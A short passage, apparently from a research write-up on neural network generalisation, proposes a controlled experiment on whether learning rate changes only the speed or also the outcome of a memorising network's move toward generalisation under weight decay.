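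A stronger version would copy one memorising network several times and train each copy further at a different learning rate with the same weight decay. The experimenter would plot test accuracy against accumulated decay instead of steps, repeat the procedure from several starting networks, and include every failed run. If the learning rate only affects speed, the curves should roughly coincide. If it affects which solution the network reaches, some copies should stay at low test accuracy however long they train. None of the studies in the table combines all these controls.
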